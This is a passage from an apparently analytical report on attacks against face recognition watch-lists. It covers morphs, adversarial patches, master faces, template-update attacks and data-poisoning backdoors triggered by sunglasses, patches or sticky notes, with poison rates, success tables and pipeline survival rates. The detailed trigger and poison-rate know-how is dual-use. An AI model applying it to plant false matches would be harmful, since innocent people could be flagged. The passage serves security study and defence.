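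### Pictures that match people without an accessory

Other poisoned enrolment images match people who wear nothing unusual and stand in normal light. The best known is the face morph, a picture that blends two or more people so that each of them matches it. *UniID*, a 2024 security conference paper by Wu, Cheng and colleagues, describes two ways to make one. Software can blend the photographs, or combine their embeddings and generate a realistic face that matches the combined embedding. Morphs have fooled human experts as well as facial recognition software.

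A morph has to stay close to everyone in it, which limits how many people it can serve. Suppose k people have embeddings of length 1, and any two of them have a similarity of ρ. The average of their embeddings then has a similarity with each person of

√( (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k )

No other embedding can be closer to all of them at once. For k unrelated people, ρ is 0 and the formula gives a similarity of 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two people, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. At a threshold of 0.35, even a perfect blend could match no more than eight unrelated people. People who resemble each other are easier to combine, and with ρ at 0.2 the similarity for ten people rises to 0.53.

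FIBA has no such limit. In the simplified calculation above, two wearers have a similarity of a² however many others wear the same pattern.

Wu and colleagues wanted to achieve the effect of a morphed photo with a real face in front of a camera. In their attack, also called UniID, an insider enrols while wearing a small patch on the face. A computer designs the patch to move the insider's embedding towards the average of several accomplices' embeddings. The accomplices can later pass as the insider without any disguise, and the insider still matches. Unlike FIBA, the attack requires photographs of the accomplices in advance.

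In a first trial with ten accomplices chosen at random, the patch worked for 9 of the 10 individuals but only 10 of the 45 possible pairs and 4 of the 120 groups of three. It failed for all 848 larger groups. The researchers then improved the method and selected accomplices who resembled the insider and each other, as the formula would recommend. They counted an attack as a success only if every accomplice in the group matched:

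| Accomplices | Average of six known networks | ArcFace-18, unknown to the attacker | Face++ | ArcSoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 95% | 81% | 86% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 79% | 45% | 27% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 45% | 20% | 12% |

The paper's headline figure for systems unknown to the attacker is a success rate of up to 79% "in 3-user scenarios", meaning the insider and two accomplices. That figure is for ArcFace-18, a research network. The commercial products resisted the attack better. The attack worked poorly for larger groups even on networks the attacker knew, with average success rates of 38.8% for five accomplices and 11.3% for ten.

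Tests with 20 volunteers and printed patches gave similar results. One accomplice passed 87% of the time on Face++ and 86% on ArcSoft, and pairs passed 41% and 47% of the time. With three or more accomplices, the rate fell to 2% or less. A higher threshold also weakens the attack. On the one network where Wu and colleagues varied the threshold, the patch could work for more than two accomplices only at thresholds up to 0.56. They do not recommend raising the threshold as a defence, because at the strictest settings the network rejected nearly 40% of legitimate users.

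On a watch-list, a UniID entry could flag a few particular people whatever they wore. An attacker who wanted just one innocent person flagged wouldn't need a patch and could enrol that person's photograph under the wrong name.

### Pictures that match strangers at large

A picture might even match people whose faces the attacker has never seen. As k grows, the formula for a blend levels off at √ρ, where ρ is the average similarity between strangers' embeddings. If ρ were zero, this limit would be zero too, and no picture could match everybody. If ρ were 0.1, the limit would be about 0.32, which could be enough for a system with a low threshold.

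In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021), Amada, Liew and colleagues at NEC altered an ordinary photograph with noise too faint for people to notice. They adjusted the noise so that a face recognition network would match the photograph to as many people as possible. On VGG2, one of the four networks they used, the altered photograph matched 99% of the people tested, including people whose pictures were not used to design the noise. On InsightFace, the strongest of the four, it matched about 25%.

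They conclude that embeddings of different people are more concentrated than researchers had expected. A set of 512 numbers has room to keep a huge number of people apart, but the networks they tested seem to use only part of it.

The thresholds in this experiment were very loose, however, and let through roughly 6% to 11% of ordinary strangers before the researchers added any noise. When Amada and colleagues designed the noise on one network and tested it on another, the best rate was 10%, about the same as with an unaltered photograph. The noise also has to reach the system as a digital file, so the method suits a gallery that accepts uploaded pictures better than one that photographs people on the spot.

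In more recent work on faces that match many people, the attacker presents a synthetic "master face" to the camera instead of enrolling it, and hopes that it resembles someone in the gallery. Earlier master faces did no better on modern systems than ordinary strangers would. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* by buying access to the same commercial service that the target used and learning how it arranges faces. Within 30 tries, their faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as the false match rate would predict.

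The chance of success was still small. With a false match rate of one in 100,000, an ordinary impostor who makes 30 tries against one entry has about a 0.03% chance of a match. Multiplying that by 9.5 gives roughly 0.3%. At a rate of one in 10,000, where the largest improvement was 8.2-fold, the same calculation gives about 2.5%. By comparison, ArcSoft matched 24 of 25 pairs when the attacker had also tampered with the enrolment picture. Paik and colleagues excluded such attacks because they assume a realistic outsider has no privileged access to enrolment. Whether that assumption holds depends on who can add a picture to the gallery.

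### Entries that change after enrolment

A gallery entry can also become corrupted after an honest enrolment. Some systems update their stored pictures automatically so they still recognise someone who has aged or grown a beard. Apple's Face ID, for example, can add a new sample after it accepts a face, or after it rejects one and the user then types the correct passcode.

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic of the University of Oxford show in *Biometric Backdoors* how an attacker could exploit a system that updates a person's stored entry with newly accepted samples. The attacker starts from a single photograph of the victim and puts on coloured glasses that make the system accept them as the victim. The system stores the new sample, which moves the entry slightly towards the attacker's face. The attacker returns with glasses that change their appearance a little less, and the entry moves again.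 Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses, while the victim continues to use it normally.

The researchers simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims by adding glasses to photographs. They counted it as a success once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary pictures. When the attacker knew the network, the attack succeeded within ten attempts in over 70% of cases. It was faster against systems that compared a new face with the most similar stored sample. When such a system gave all stored samples equal weight, a single bad sample was enough in 38% to 61% of cases, depending on the network. Giving recent samples more weight raised this to between 86% and 98%. The attack took longer against systems that compared the new face with the average of all stored samples, because one bad sample changes the average only slightly.

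When the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network, the success rate fell to around 15%. Most of these failures happened at the start, because the system never accepted the attacker's glasses and so never stored a bad sample.

The corrupted entry matched one extra person and barely changed the false match rate for everyone else, so the attack is a poor way to flag a crowd. But the same mechanism could operate by accident on a watch-list that added camera pictures to its entries after each alert. One false match would store an innocent person's face under the listed name, making that person more likely to match again. To prevent this, staff would have to confirm each alert before the system added the picture.

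Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a way to detect the attack. The attacker's samples all shift the entry towards one face, while ordinary changes tend to be less consistent in direction. Their method measures the direction of each new sample from the centre of the entry and raises an alarm if two consecutive directions are too similar. It caught over 99% of attacks by the second sample, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's ordinary pictures. But some legitimate changes are consistent too. With the alarm set so that the share of attacks it missed equalled the share of legitimate updates it flagged, that share was between 5% and 8% overall, and between 11% and 15% when the legitimate user had started wearing glasses or sunglasses.

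## How poisoned training pictures teach a network to respond to an accessory

FIBA uses a pattern designed to work on a normal network. An attacker who can plant pictures in the training data can instead train the network to respond to an accessory, which can then be an ordinary pair of sunglasses.

### How the network learns the trigger

During training, the feature extractor has a temporary final layer that holds one arrow for each person in the training data. Le Roux and colleagues used the standard large margin method, which pulls each picture's embedding towards the arrow of the person named on its label. For a picture labelled as person t, a common version of this method raises the value of

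p = exp(s · cos(φ_t + m)) / ( exp(s · cos(φ_t + m)) + Σ exp(s · cos φ_j) )

Here φ_t is the angle between the picture's embedding and person t's arrow. The sum runs over every other person j, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The margin m makes the angle to the right person count as larger than it is, so the network must place the embedding closer to that person's arrow to reach the same p. When training ends, the developer discards the arrows and keeps the part of the network that computes embeddings.

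Suppose the attacker adds the same sunglasses to one picture each of Anna, Ben and several hundred other people, and labels all these pictures as Tom. Anna's other pictures keep their correct labels. The network now has to place Anna near Tom's arrow when she wears the sunglasses and near her own when she doesn't. Her face is the same in both cases, so the sunglasses are the only useful difference. As training continues, the sunglasses push the embedding harder towards Tom's arrow, until their effect outweighs that of the face.

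Le Roux and colleagues describe the result as a reserved region of embedding space. The network maps pictures with the trigger to this region, regardless of who is in them. In the simplified calculation for FIBA, two wearers had a similarity of a², where a was the part of the embedding that came from the pattern. Poisoned training raises a for an accessory that would otherwise have little effect. Because the network learned the response from many different faces, it also responds to the accessory on people who were not in the training data.

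The attacker can instead keep every label correct by adding the sunglasses only to pictures of Tom. This is harder for an inspector to notice than relabelled pictures, which put many different faces under one name. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that inspectors can easily remove relabelled pictures, especially when they share a visible trigger such as a special hat. But correct labels also make the backdoor harder to teach, because Tom's face already identifies him and the network can reach a high p without using the sunglasses.

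### Early attacks on networks with a fixed list of people

Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) that glasses from a shop could serve as a trigger. They trained a network called DeepID on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. To this training data they added 57 pictures that showed purple sunglasses, all labelled as one target person. The network then identified more than 90% of test faces with these sunglasses as the target, each with a probability above 0.85.

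The attacker in this experiment did not know the network's design or the rest of the training data. The researchers imagined an insider on the team that collects and labels pictures, who could add a few dozen poisoned ones without anyone noticing.

The researchers also made the sunglasses hard for inspectors to see by blending them into the planted pictures at 20% strength. With 57 such pictures, the attack again succeeded more than 90% of the time when the test faces showed the sunglasses at full strength. An inspector who looked only for a shared accessory might therefore miss the poisoned pictures, although each would still be labelled as the wrong person.

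The Berkeley team added most of its accessories with software. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used real objects throughout their main experiments. In the study, which a computer vision conference published in 2021, they photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects and collected 3,205 pictures. They then adapted three existing face recognition networks to tell the ten volunteers apart, with a quarter of the training pictures poisoned. The table gives the share of test pictures with each object that the network assigned to the target person, averaged over all ten possible targets:

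| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Sunglasses were also among the hardest triggers to detect from a network's ordinary performance. All three networks poisoned with sunglasses stayed 99% or 100% accurate on pictures without a trigger, whereas dot stickers reduced that accuracy to 90% on two of them.

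Wenger and colleagues found that an attacker needed to poison between 15% and 25% of the training pictures. The training set held only about 430 ordinary pictures, so this amounts to roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones. The Berkeley experiment needed a similar number, 57, but these made up only about 0.01% of its 600,000 training pictures, a share more than 1,000 times smaller.

The earrings failed because people don't wear them on the face. When the researchers used software to move them onto the face, the success rate was 99%. Moving the other accessories off the face lowered their success rates, from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. Maps of the network's decisions showed that they depended mainly on the face and that the edges of the picture had little influence. This agrees with the experiments in which hiding the eyes and nose did most to make strangers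 look alike, and it suggests that a hat would be a weaker trigger than glasses unless it covers part of the face.

An attacker may control only part of the training data, such as the pictures that one hired contributor supplies. To simulate this, Wenger and colleagues added pictures of their ten volunteers to a collection of pictures of 65 public figures, and labelled the volunteers' poisoned pictures as one of those figures. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but white tape dropped to 68%. They also trained the network on pictures with sunglasses or a bandana added by software, and people wearing the real objects could activate the backdoor, so an attacker doesn't have to photograph hundreds of people in the same glasses.

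### Why the early results did not carry over

Both studies attacked networks of the older design, which choose from a fixed list of names. The attacker had to make the network choose the target's name over the others on the list. In a watch-list system, the target's name may not exist as an option.

A classifier choosing from a fixed list can also pick the target when the similarity is too low for a watch-list match. If a face with the trigger has a similarity of 0.4 to the target's arrow and at most 0.2 to anyone else's, the classifier may choose the target with high confidence. A watch-list system with a threshold of 0.7 would raise no alert for the same face.

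The backdoor's location in the network also matters. Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of each network, and the final layer assigned names. A developer who builds a watch-list discards that final layer, along with any part of the backdoor it contains.

In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested whether the older attacks would work on systems that can enrol new people. The attacks worked in simple classification but performed poorly in this more realistic setting. The triggers included a hat, real sunglasses and sunglasses added by software.

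The solution was to change the training loss. Dane (2023) explains in an earlier thesis on the method, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, that the new loss has two parts. One part rewards normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, so that the network still tells people apart. The other rewards the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger is present. The network therefore learns the backdoor directly as a property of its embeddings, whereas a fixed-list attack teaches it only as a by-product of choosing names. Dane reports that the attack was highly effective.

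An attacker can change the loss only if they control the training process. A dishonest supplier that trains the network for a customer would have this control, but someone who can only slip pictures into a data set would not.

### Poisoned pictures alone are enough

Le Roux and colleagues removed this requirement. They left the large margin loss unchanged and altered only the training pictures. They started with five normal feature extractors and trained each one further on the poisoned data. Their triggers were a small square of random colours in the corner of the face, covering under 2% of the picture, and a faint wave pattern across the whole face. They didn't test glasses as a trigger for the feature extractor.

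The success rate in this experiment is the share of pairs of different people who match when both pictures show the trigger. The ranges cover seven sets of test photographs:

| Feature extractor | Relabelled, square | Relabelled, wave | One person's pictures, square | One person's pictures, wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 100% | 100% | 0.5–7.3% | 9–34% |
| IRSE50 | 100% | 100% | 1.6–13.7% (training failed) | 36–60% |
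| MobileFaceNet | 100% | 100% | 0.1–3.5% | 25–62% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 100% | 0.1–2.5% | 6–23% |
| RobFaceNet | 100% | 100% | 0.3–6.0% | 44–84% |

The researchers poisoned 5% of the training pictures in the relabelled attacks. They give a rate of 30% for the attacks with correct labels, which presumably means 30% of the target person's pictures, since one person could hardly supply 30% of a data set of thousands of people.

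The results fit the account of Anna and Tom. When many people's pictures carried Tom's label, the network had to use the trigger and did so every time. When only Tom's own pictures showed the trigger, the network mostly disregarded the small square but relied to some extent on the wave, which covers the whole face and is harder to disregard.

One attack with correct labels did reach 100%, on MobileFaceNet with a pattern from FIBA as the trigger. But this pattern already works on normal networks. In tests of a whole recognition pipeline, it made 97% of pairs match on an unpoisoned MobileFaceNet. The 100% result is therefore weak evidence of what the poisoned pictures taught the network.

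The finding that poisoned pictures are enough seems to contradict Voth and colleagues, who reported that ordinary poisoning attacks failed. The results probably differ because the two teams trained their networks differently. The older attacks that Voth and colleagues reproduced used networks that had learned to tell apart at most 100 people and also made many errors on ordinary faces. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned a large data set and trained with a loss meant for embeddings. A network that already tells strangers apart well can apparently learn to group people who wear a trigger without a special loss.

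Ordinary accuracy gave little sign of the backdoor. At a threshold that accepted one stranger in 1,000, ResNet50 missed 5.8% of genuine matches before the attack and 5.4% afterwards. Other networks also changed little or improved, perhaps because the poisoned versions had trained for longer, but MobileFaceNet got somewhat worse. At a threshold that accepted one stranger in 10,000, its miss rate rose from 15.3% to 20.1%. A buyer could notice a change of that size only by comparing the network with a clean version of itself.

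The paper's detailed results for IRSE50 list accuracies as low as 53% for one relabelled version, but its other measures look normal. Some rows are probably in the wrong order, because according to the text, a different version of IRSE50 failed to train.

The thresholds in these tests were much looser than a watch-list could use. In one pipeline test where the trigger had no effect, about 3% of pairs of different people still matched on MobileFaceNet. The station in the earlier example would need a false-match rate about 30,000 times lower. Many triggered pairs might match at a strict threshold, since training pulls triggered pictures together as if they showed one person, and genuine pairs often pass strict thresholds. But the 100% in the table isn't evidence of how many would.

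### How few pictures are enough

Le Roux and colleagues then reduced the share of poisoned pictures to find out when the attack would fail. They did this with relabelled pictures, the small square and MobileFaceNet. The network trains on batches of 1,024 pictures and adjusts itself after each batch. The third column is a calculation, which assumes that the poisoned pictures fall into batches at random:

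| Poison rate | Poisoned pictures per million | Batches with at least one | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50,000 | nearly all | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | nearly all | 100% |
| 0.005 | 5,000 | 99% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 64% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 500 | 40% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10% | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack's success rate stays near 100% when as few as one training picture in 2,000 is poisoned, but falls to between 0.4% and 4.2% at one in 10,000. Those remaining matches may largely be strangers who would have matched without a trigger.

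The researchers attribute the collapse to batches that contain no poisoned picture. During each of these batches, the network adjusts to ordinary faces and loses a little of its learned response to the trigger. At very low rates, it loses too much of that response before the next poisoned picture arrives. At a rate of 0.0005, most batches already contain no poisoned picture, yet the network learns the backdoor, so it can evidently retain the response over a gap of a few batches. At 0.0001, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned picture.

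This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Reducing the poison rate lengthens the gaps and reduces the total number of poisoned pictures, and either change could cause the failure. Separating them would require keeping the poison rate fixed and varying the batch size. If forgetting is the cause, larger batches should make the attack work at lower rates.

One picture in 10,000 is also unlikely to be a safe limit for every system. The Berkeley team's attack used 57 pictures in 600,000, slightly below that rate, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Their network had a fixed list of people, and their sunglasses covered much more of the face than the small square. Either difference could make a backdoor easier to learn.

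A weakness of the attack with relabelled pictures is that all the poisoned pictures carry one person's name. At a rate of 0.0005, a data set of 5 million pictures would contain 2,500 extra pictures under that name. Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many people and limiting the number of pictures for each. They also noticed that a network trained from scratch usually learns the trigger faster than it learns real faces, which gave them the idea of removing suspicious identities early in training as a defence.

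### The gallery entry must show the trigger too

Every success rate in the two tables above comes from pairs in which both people showed the trigger. The main limit of an all-to-one attack is that the backdoor moves wearers' embeddings into the reserved region but doesn't move the gallery entries. A suspect enrolled from an ordinary photograph has an embedding outside that region, so people in the trigger sunglasses shouldn't match that suspect any more often than before.

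To cause false alerts, the attacker therefore also needs a gallery entry with the trigger, normally from an accomplice. If the trigger is an ordinary accessory, an operator might create such an entry by accident. Rite Aid's staff regularly enrolled people in glasses, and if one of those people had worn the trigger, a backdoor would have worked with that entry as it would with an accomplice's.

The person whose name the attacker used in training may be an exception. In the earlier example, Tom's ordinary pictures and the pictures of strangers in sunglasses carried the same label, so the network learned to place them close together. If Tom were on the watch-list, strangers in the sunglasses might match his ordinary photograph. The tests by Le Roux and colleagues used people who were not in the training data, so their success rates don't cover this case. To exploit it, an attacker would have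 to know before training who would be on a future watch-list.

### Attempts to match every entry

An attacker would have an easier task if the trigger could match untouched entries. Le Roux and colleagues call this a master face attack and tried two ways of teaching it. In one, they added the trigger to random pictures and shuffled the names on them. In the other, they kept the correct names and changed the training loss to

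L = L_face + λ · D

where L_face is the ordinary loss, D is the average distance between the embeddings of pictures with and without the trigger, and λ sets how much this distance matters. Lowering D should move triggered faces closer to everyone else's.

Neither method worked well. The highest success rate on any set of test pictures was 15.2%, for GhostFaceNetV2, which had the lowest ordinary accuracy on most of the tests. No rate exceeded 6.3% for the other four networks, and some of those matches would probably have occurred without a trigger.

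One reason is geometric. The limit on blended faces applies here too, and large margin training lowers it by pushing different people's faces further apart. A network that tells people apart well therefore has little room for a face that matches them all. More poisoned pictures can't change that without also reducing the network's ordinary accuracy.

The shuffled names had an unexpected effect. On three of the networks, triggered faces matched almost no untouched entries, with success rates between 0% and 0.1%. But when both pictures showed the trigger, the networks trained on shuffled names matched between 95.5% and 100% of pairs. This is probably because the trigger had no consistent link to who was in the picture, so the best the network could do was place all such pictures in one spot away from everybody, again a reserved region. For the small square, this effect largely disappeared when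 the pictures passed through a whole recognition pipeline.

An earlier attack did produce matches with untouched entries, but on a different kind of system. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) attacked a network that takes two pictures and directly computes the probability that they show the same person. Two identical branches each turn one picture into 1,792 numbers. The network takes the absolute differences between corresponding numbers and passes them to two further layers, which compute the probability.

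The trigger was one particular person's face, with no accessory. The researchers replaced one face in a small share of the training pairs with a picture of this person and labelled the pair as a match. They repeated the experiment with each of the three authors as the master face, and tested new photographs of that author against 5,749 enrolled faces:

| Share of poisoned pairs | Success rate, one attempt |
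|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% |
| 1% | 56–79% |
| 2% | 82–97% |
| 3% | 85–98% |

When 3% of pairs were poisoned, each author could impersonate about 99% of the enrolled people within three attempts. Ordinary accuracy fell from 94.5% to between 93.1% and 94.4%.

Guo and colleagues kept the two branches fixed and trained only the layers that compare their outputs, so the entire backdoor is in those layers. It avoids the geometric limit because the layers can learn an exception for one face. Cosine similarity is a fixed formula with nothing to train, so a watch-list that uses it to compare embeddings can't have this backdoor in its comparison step. For a product with a learned comparison stage, a clean feature extractor would not be enough to rule the backdoor out.

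The attack also requires full control of training. It makes one person match many entries, so on a watch-list, whoever had the master face would set off alerts for nearly everyone listed. An all-to-one attack instead makes many people match a single entry.

### Tying one person to another

A one-to-one backdoor is narrower still. It teaches the network to place one chosen person's embedding near another's, so that the first person matches the second. In a doctoral thesis, Unnervik (2024) demonstrated backdoor attacks on large face recognition networks and examined how their success depends on the choice of identities. That choice matters because the attacker has to pick both people before training, and the backdoor does not work for any other pair.

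Unlike an all-to-one attack, a one-to-one backdoor could work against an ordinary gallery photograph and flag someone who wears nothing unusual. It would suit an attacker who can influence the training but has no access to the gallery. An operator who checked every reference picture would find nothing wrong.

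## Whether the trigger survives cameras, liveness checks and changing light

The success rates near 100% for poisoned training pictures come from an easy test. Le Roux and colleagues added the trigger to faces that were already cropped and aligned, then gave the pictures straight to the feature extractor. In a working system, a camera photographs the trigger, and the picture must get through detection, alignment and often a liveness check before it reaches the feature extractor.

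Their study, first released as *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (2025), also followed pictures containing the trigger through all these stages. The researchers combined two detectors, two liveness models and five feature extractors into 20 pipelines, and tampered with at most one network at a time.

An attack that works on cropped pictures can fail in a full pipeline. Le Roux and colleagues taught a liveness model to accept fake faces, such as printed photographs, if they showed a small computed patch. This worked every time on cropped pictures, but in a full pipeline the model accepted 7.0% of fakes with the patch and 7.9% without it. They suspect that alignment destroys the patch's fine detail.

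### The survival rate

To measure the effect of the whole pipeline, Le Roux and colleagues multiply three shares:

survival rate = detected × passed as live × matched

The first factor is essentially the share of triggered faces that the detector finds. The next is the share of those faces that the liveness model accepts, and the last is the share of the remaining pairs of different people that match. For the small square of random colours on MobileFaceNet, in a pipeline with a detector called MobileNetV1 and a liveness model called AENet, the calculation is

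99.0% × 20.5% × 97.8% ≈ 19.8%

The same attack succeeded 100% of the time on cropped pictures. The backdoor in the feature extractor still works almost perfectly on the faces that reach it, but about four in five faces never reach it.

The formula counts detection and liveness only once, although both pictures in a pair show the trigger, so it applies only if the accomplice's picture is already in the gallery. If the accomplice also had to pass both stages at the first attempt, the rate would be about 4%. But an accomplice may be able to try again, and staff who upload a photograph to a watch-list may not run a liveness check on it.

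The matching threshold was again too loose for a watch-list. A stricter one might reduce the 97.8%, and the survival rate with it.

### What the liveness model did to ordinary faces

In a later version of the paper, a column labelled as a false rejection rate lists 96.0% for the untampered liveness model. This appears to mean that the model rejected 96.0% of ordinary live faces, which would make the whole experiment hard to interpret.

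The label is almost certainly a mistake. The first version of the paper gives the same 96.0% as an acceptance rate, and its text describes patches as sharply reducing the share of faces that pass. The model also classified 95.3% of pictures correctly when the researchers tested it alone, which doesn't fit a model that rejects nearly every real person.

The correction doesn't change the survival rates, since the formula uses only the figure for triggered faces, but it reverses the apparent effect of the square. The square reduced the share of faces that passed as live from 96.0% to 20.5%. Anyone who took the label literally would conclude that the square had raised the share from 4.0% to 20.5%, and so helped people get past the check.

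Le Roux and colleagues don't establish why the model rejected so many of these faces. It had learned to recognise fakes such as printed photographs, and a square digitally pasted onto a face may look like part of a print.

### A camera without a liveness check

A door needs a liveness check because an intruder might hold up someone else's photograph. Cameras that search a crowd for listed people have less need of one and may not have it. Removing that factor from the worked example gives

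99.0% × 97.8% ≈ 97%

This is an estimate because the researchers measured the matching rate only on faces that had passed the liveness model. The rejected faces might have matched less often, but the 100% success rate on cropped pictures suggests that the difference would be small.

The table gives results for the same pipeline with different attacks. The last column repeats the estimate without a liveness stage:

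| Where the attacker intervened | Trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate | Estimate without liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | Small square | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 97% |
| Feature extractor | Wave over the whole face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 90% |
| Gallery only | FIBA pattern | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% | 95% |
| Detector, moved landmarks | Wave over the whole face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 96% |
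| Detector, false face | Wave over a square area | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% | 99% |
| Liveness model | Wave over the whole face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | – |
| Liveness model | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | – |

The wave is a much better trigger for the feature extractor than the small square when there is a liveness check, but the square is slightly better when there isn't. An operator who read only the survival rates might dismiss small patterns, although they could be more dangerous on a street camera, where there is no liveness check.

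FIBA's low survival rate also depends on how the researchers tested it. They added the pattern with software, whereas Chen and colleagues often got printed patterns past door terminals' liveness checks.

### Patterns that cover the whole face

The wave changes every part of the face slightly, and the liveness model accepted most faces that showed it. When the feature extractor was poisoned, the wave's survival rate averaged 64.1% across all 20 pipelines, compared with 19.7% for the small square.

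A faint wave pattern across the whole face is hard to wear, and Le Roux and colleagues describe such triggers as hardly possible to use in real life. The nearest physical equivalent is the flickering lamp that Li and colleagues tested, which stopped working as a trigger at 1.5 metres.

The wave's survival rate also overstates the effect of poisoned training. When the researchers tampered only with the liveness model, the normal MobileFaceNet still matched 89.6% of pairs that showed the wave. It matched only 2.9% of pairs with the small square, so poisoned training was responsible for nearly all of that trigger's matches.

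### What a shared pair of glasses did to normal networks

The glasses in the table come from the Berkeley study of poisoned training data. Here the researchers used them as a trigger for the liveness model and did not alter the feature extractor. Even so, MobileFaceNet matched 62.5% of pairs of different people when both wore the glasses, compared with 3.4% when neither did. On IRSE50, a stronger network, the glasses raised the rate from 0.7% to 23.8%.

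The other three feature extractors had the same problem, with increases from about sixfold to more than twentyfold. This is similar to what NIST found when both pictures showed a face mask, and it provides some of the missing evidence about glasses.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Software drew identical glasses over everyone's eyes, so the pictures had more in common than photographs of people wearing the same model would. The faces were also fakes from a collection used to test liveness checks, because the attack was meant to get fakes accepted. Real glasses on real people would probably have a smaller effect, but these results still give operators good reason to avoid reference pictures with distinctive glasses, even if nobody has tampered with the software.

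### Backdoors in the detector

The detector only finds faces and does not identify them, but every later stage depends on its output. Le Roux and colleagues found two ways to exploit this dependence.

In one attack, the detector learns to mislocate the eyes, nose and mouth when the trigger is present. Alignment then rotates and crops the face incorrectly, so the feature extractor receives a distorted picture of a kind absent from its training data. Distorted pictures of different people tend to match each other, and an untampered feature extractor matched 98.3% of these pairs. Deng and colleagues similarly found that unrecognisable faces cluster together.

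The other attack trains the detector to identify a patch as a face. The pipeline then aligns the patch and computes an embedding for it, as it would for a real face. Two pictures of the same patch produce similar embeddings, so the match hardly depends on who is carrying it.

As with a poisoned feature extractor, both attacks still require a gallery entry that shows the trigger.

The highest survival rate in the table, 93.4%, depends heavily on the liveness model. AENet accepted 97.6% of the misaligned faces, but the other model, MobileNetV2, accepted only 1.6%, which reduced the survival rate to around 1%. The false-face attack was less sensitive to this choice. Its survival rate averaged 74.8% across the 20 pipelines when the trigger was a wave, but only 19.4% when it was a patch of random colours.

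Some of the paper's averages should be read with care because they are the product of the average rates for each stage. This method gives 36.5% for the moved-landmark attack with the wave, but few pipelines came close to that figure. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with AENet and hardly ever with MobileNetV2, so a buyer would learn more from testing the exact combination of networks in a product than from the average.

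A detector with a wave backdoor was still the most effective way to cause these false matches in 16 of the 20 pipelines. In tests with printed triggers in front of a webcam, the false-face trigger worked reliably, while the landmark trigger made the detector flicker between correct and incorrect positions. On a watch-list, that flicker could mean only some frames of the same person match.

### Backdoors in the liveness model

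To create a backdoor in the liveness model, the researchers added the trigger to pictures of fakes and labelled them as live. The finished model accepted every cropped picture of a fake that contained the trigger. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) proposes another attack of this kind and describes research on the subject as limited.

The survival rates of up to 82.5% in the example pipeline are hard to compare with the others in the table, because the researchers tested these backdoors on 2,048 pictures of fakes and the other attacks on 2,048 pictures of live people. The 82.5% therefore applies to someone who presents a picture of a face with the trigger. The researchers did not test these backdoors on people who walk past a camera wearing the trigger themselves. The model would probably accept them too, since it has learned to treat the trigger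 as a sign of life.

Once faces pass the liveness check, the trigger also has to make them match. With the small square, the liveness model accepted 43.3% of fakes, up from 18.8%, but the survival rate was only 1.2% because an untampered feature extractor doesn't respond to the square. A liveness backdoor is dangerous mainly when the trigger already makes strangers look alike, as the wave and the glasses do. The attack doesn't apply to a watch-list with no liveness stage.

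### Adding a picture-quality check

Some systems also reject pictures of poor quality, for example those that are blurred. Le Roux and colleagues left this stage out of their main tests because they wanted to study uncontrolled pictures, where industry experts had advised them that it might not be appropriate. They ran a small additional test with one quality model, called CR-FIQA, and three triggers on MobileFaceNet:

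| Trigger | Passed quality check | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 90.3% | 59.4% | 96.6% | 51.3% |
| Pattern in the shape used by FIBA | 79.1% | 59.7% | 96.8% | 45.1% |
| Wave over the whole face | 70.2% | 90.4% | 49.8% | 29.8% |

The small square's survival rate was 19.8% in the main test and 51.3% with the extra quality check, but the check alone can't explain the increase. With the check, about 54% of the detected faces with the square (90.3% × 59.4%) passed both quality and liveness. In the main test, only 20.5% passed liveness. An additional filter can remove faces but can't make the liveness model accept more of the same ones, so the two tests must have differed in some other way that the paper doesn't explain.

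The survival rates with and without the quality check are therefore not comparable. Between 70% and 90% of triggered pictures passed the quality check, which is the more useful result. The check measures whether a face is suitable for recognition, and a clear photograph with a small pattern can meet that standard. The researchers also found that some of their triggered pictures met the passport photograph rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

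### The sticky-note experiment

Almost all these triggers existed only in software. To test a physical object, Le Roux and colleagues trained a backdoor into MobileFaceNet with a beige sticky note as the trigger. They photographed the note 20 times, varying its position and the lighting, and added these pictures to faces in the training data. On cropped pictures, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time.

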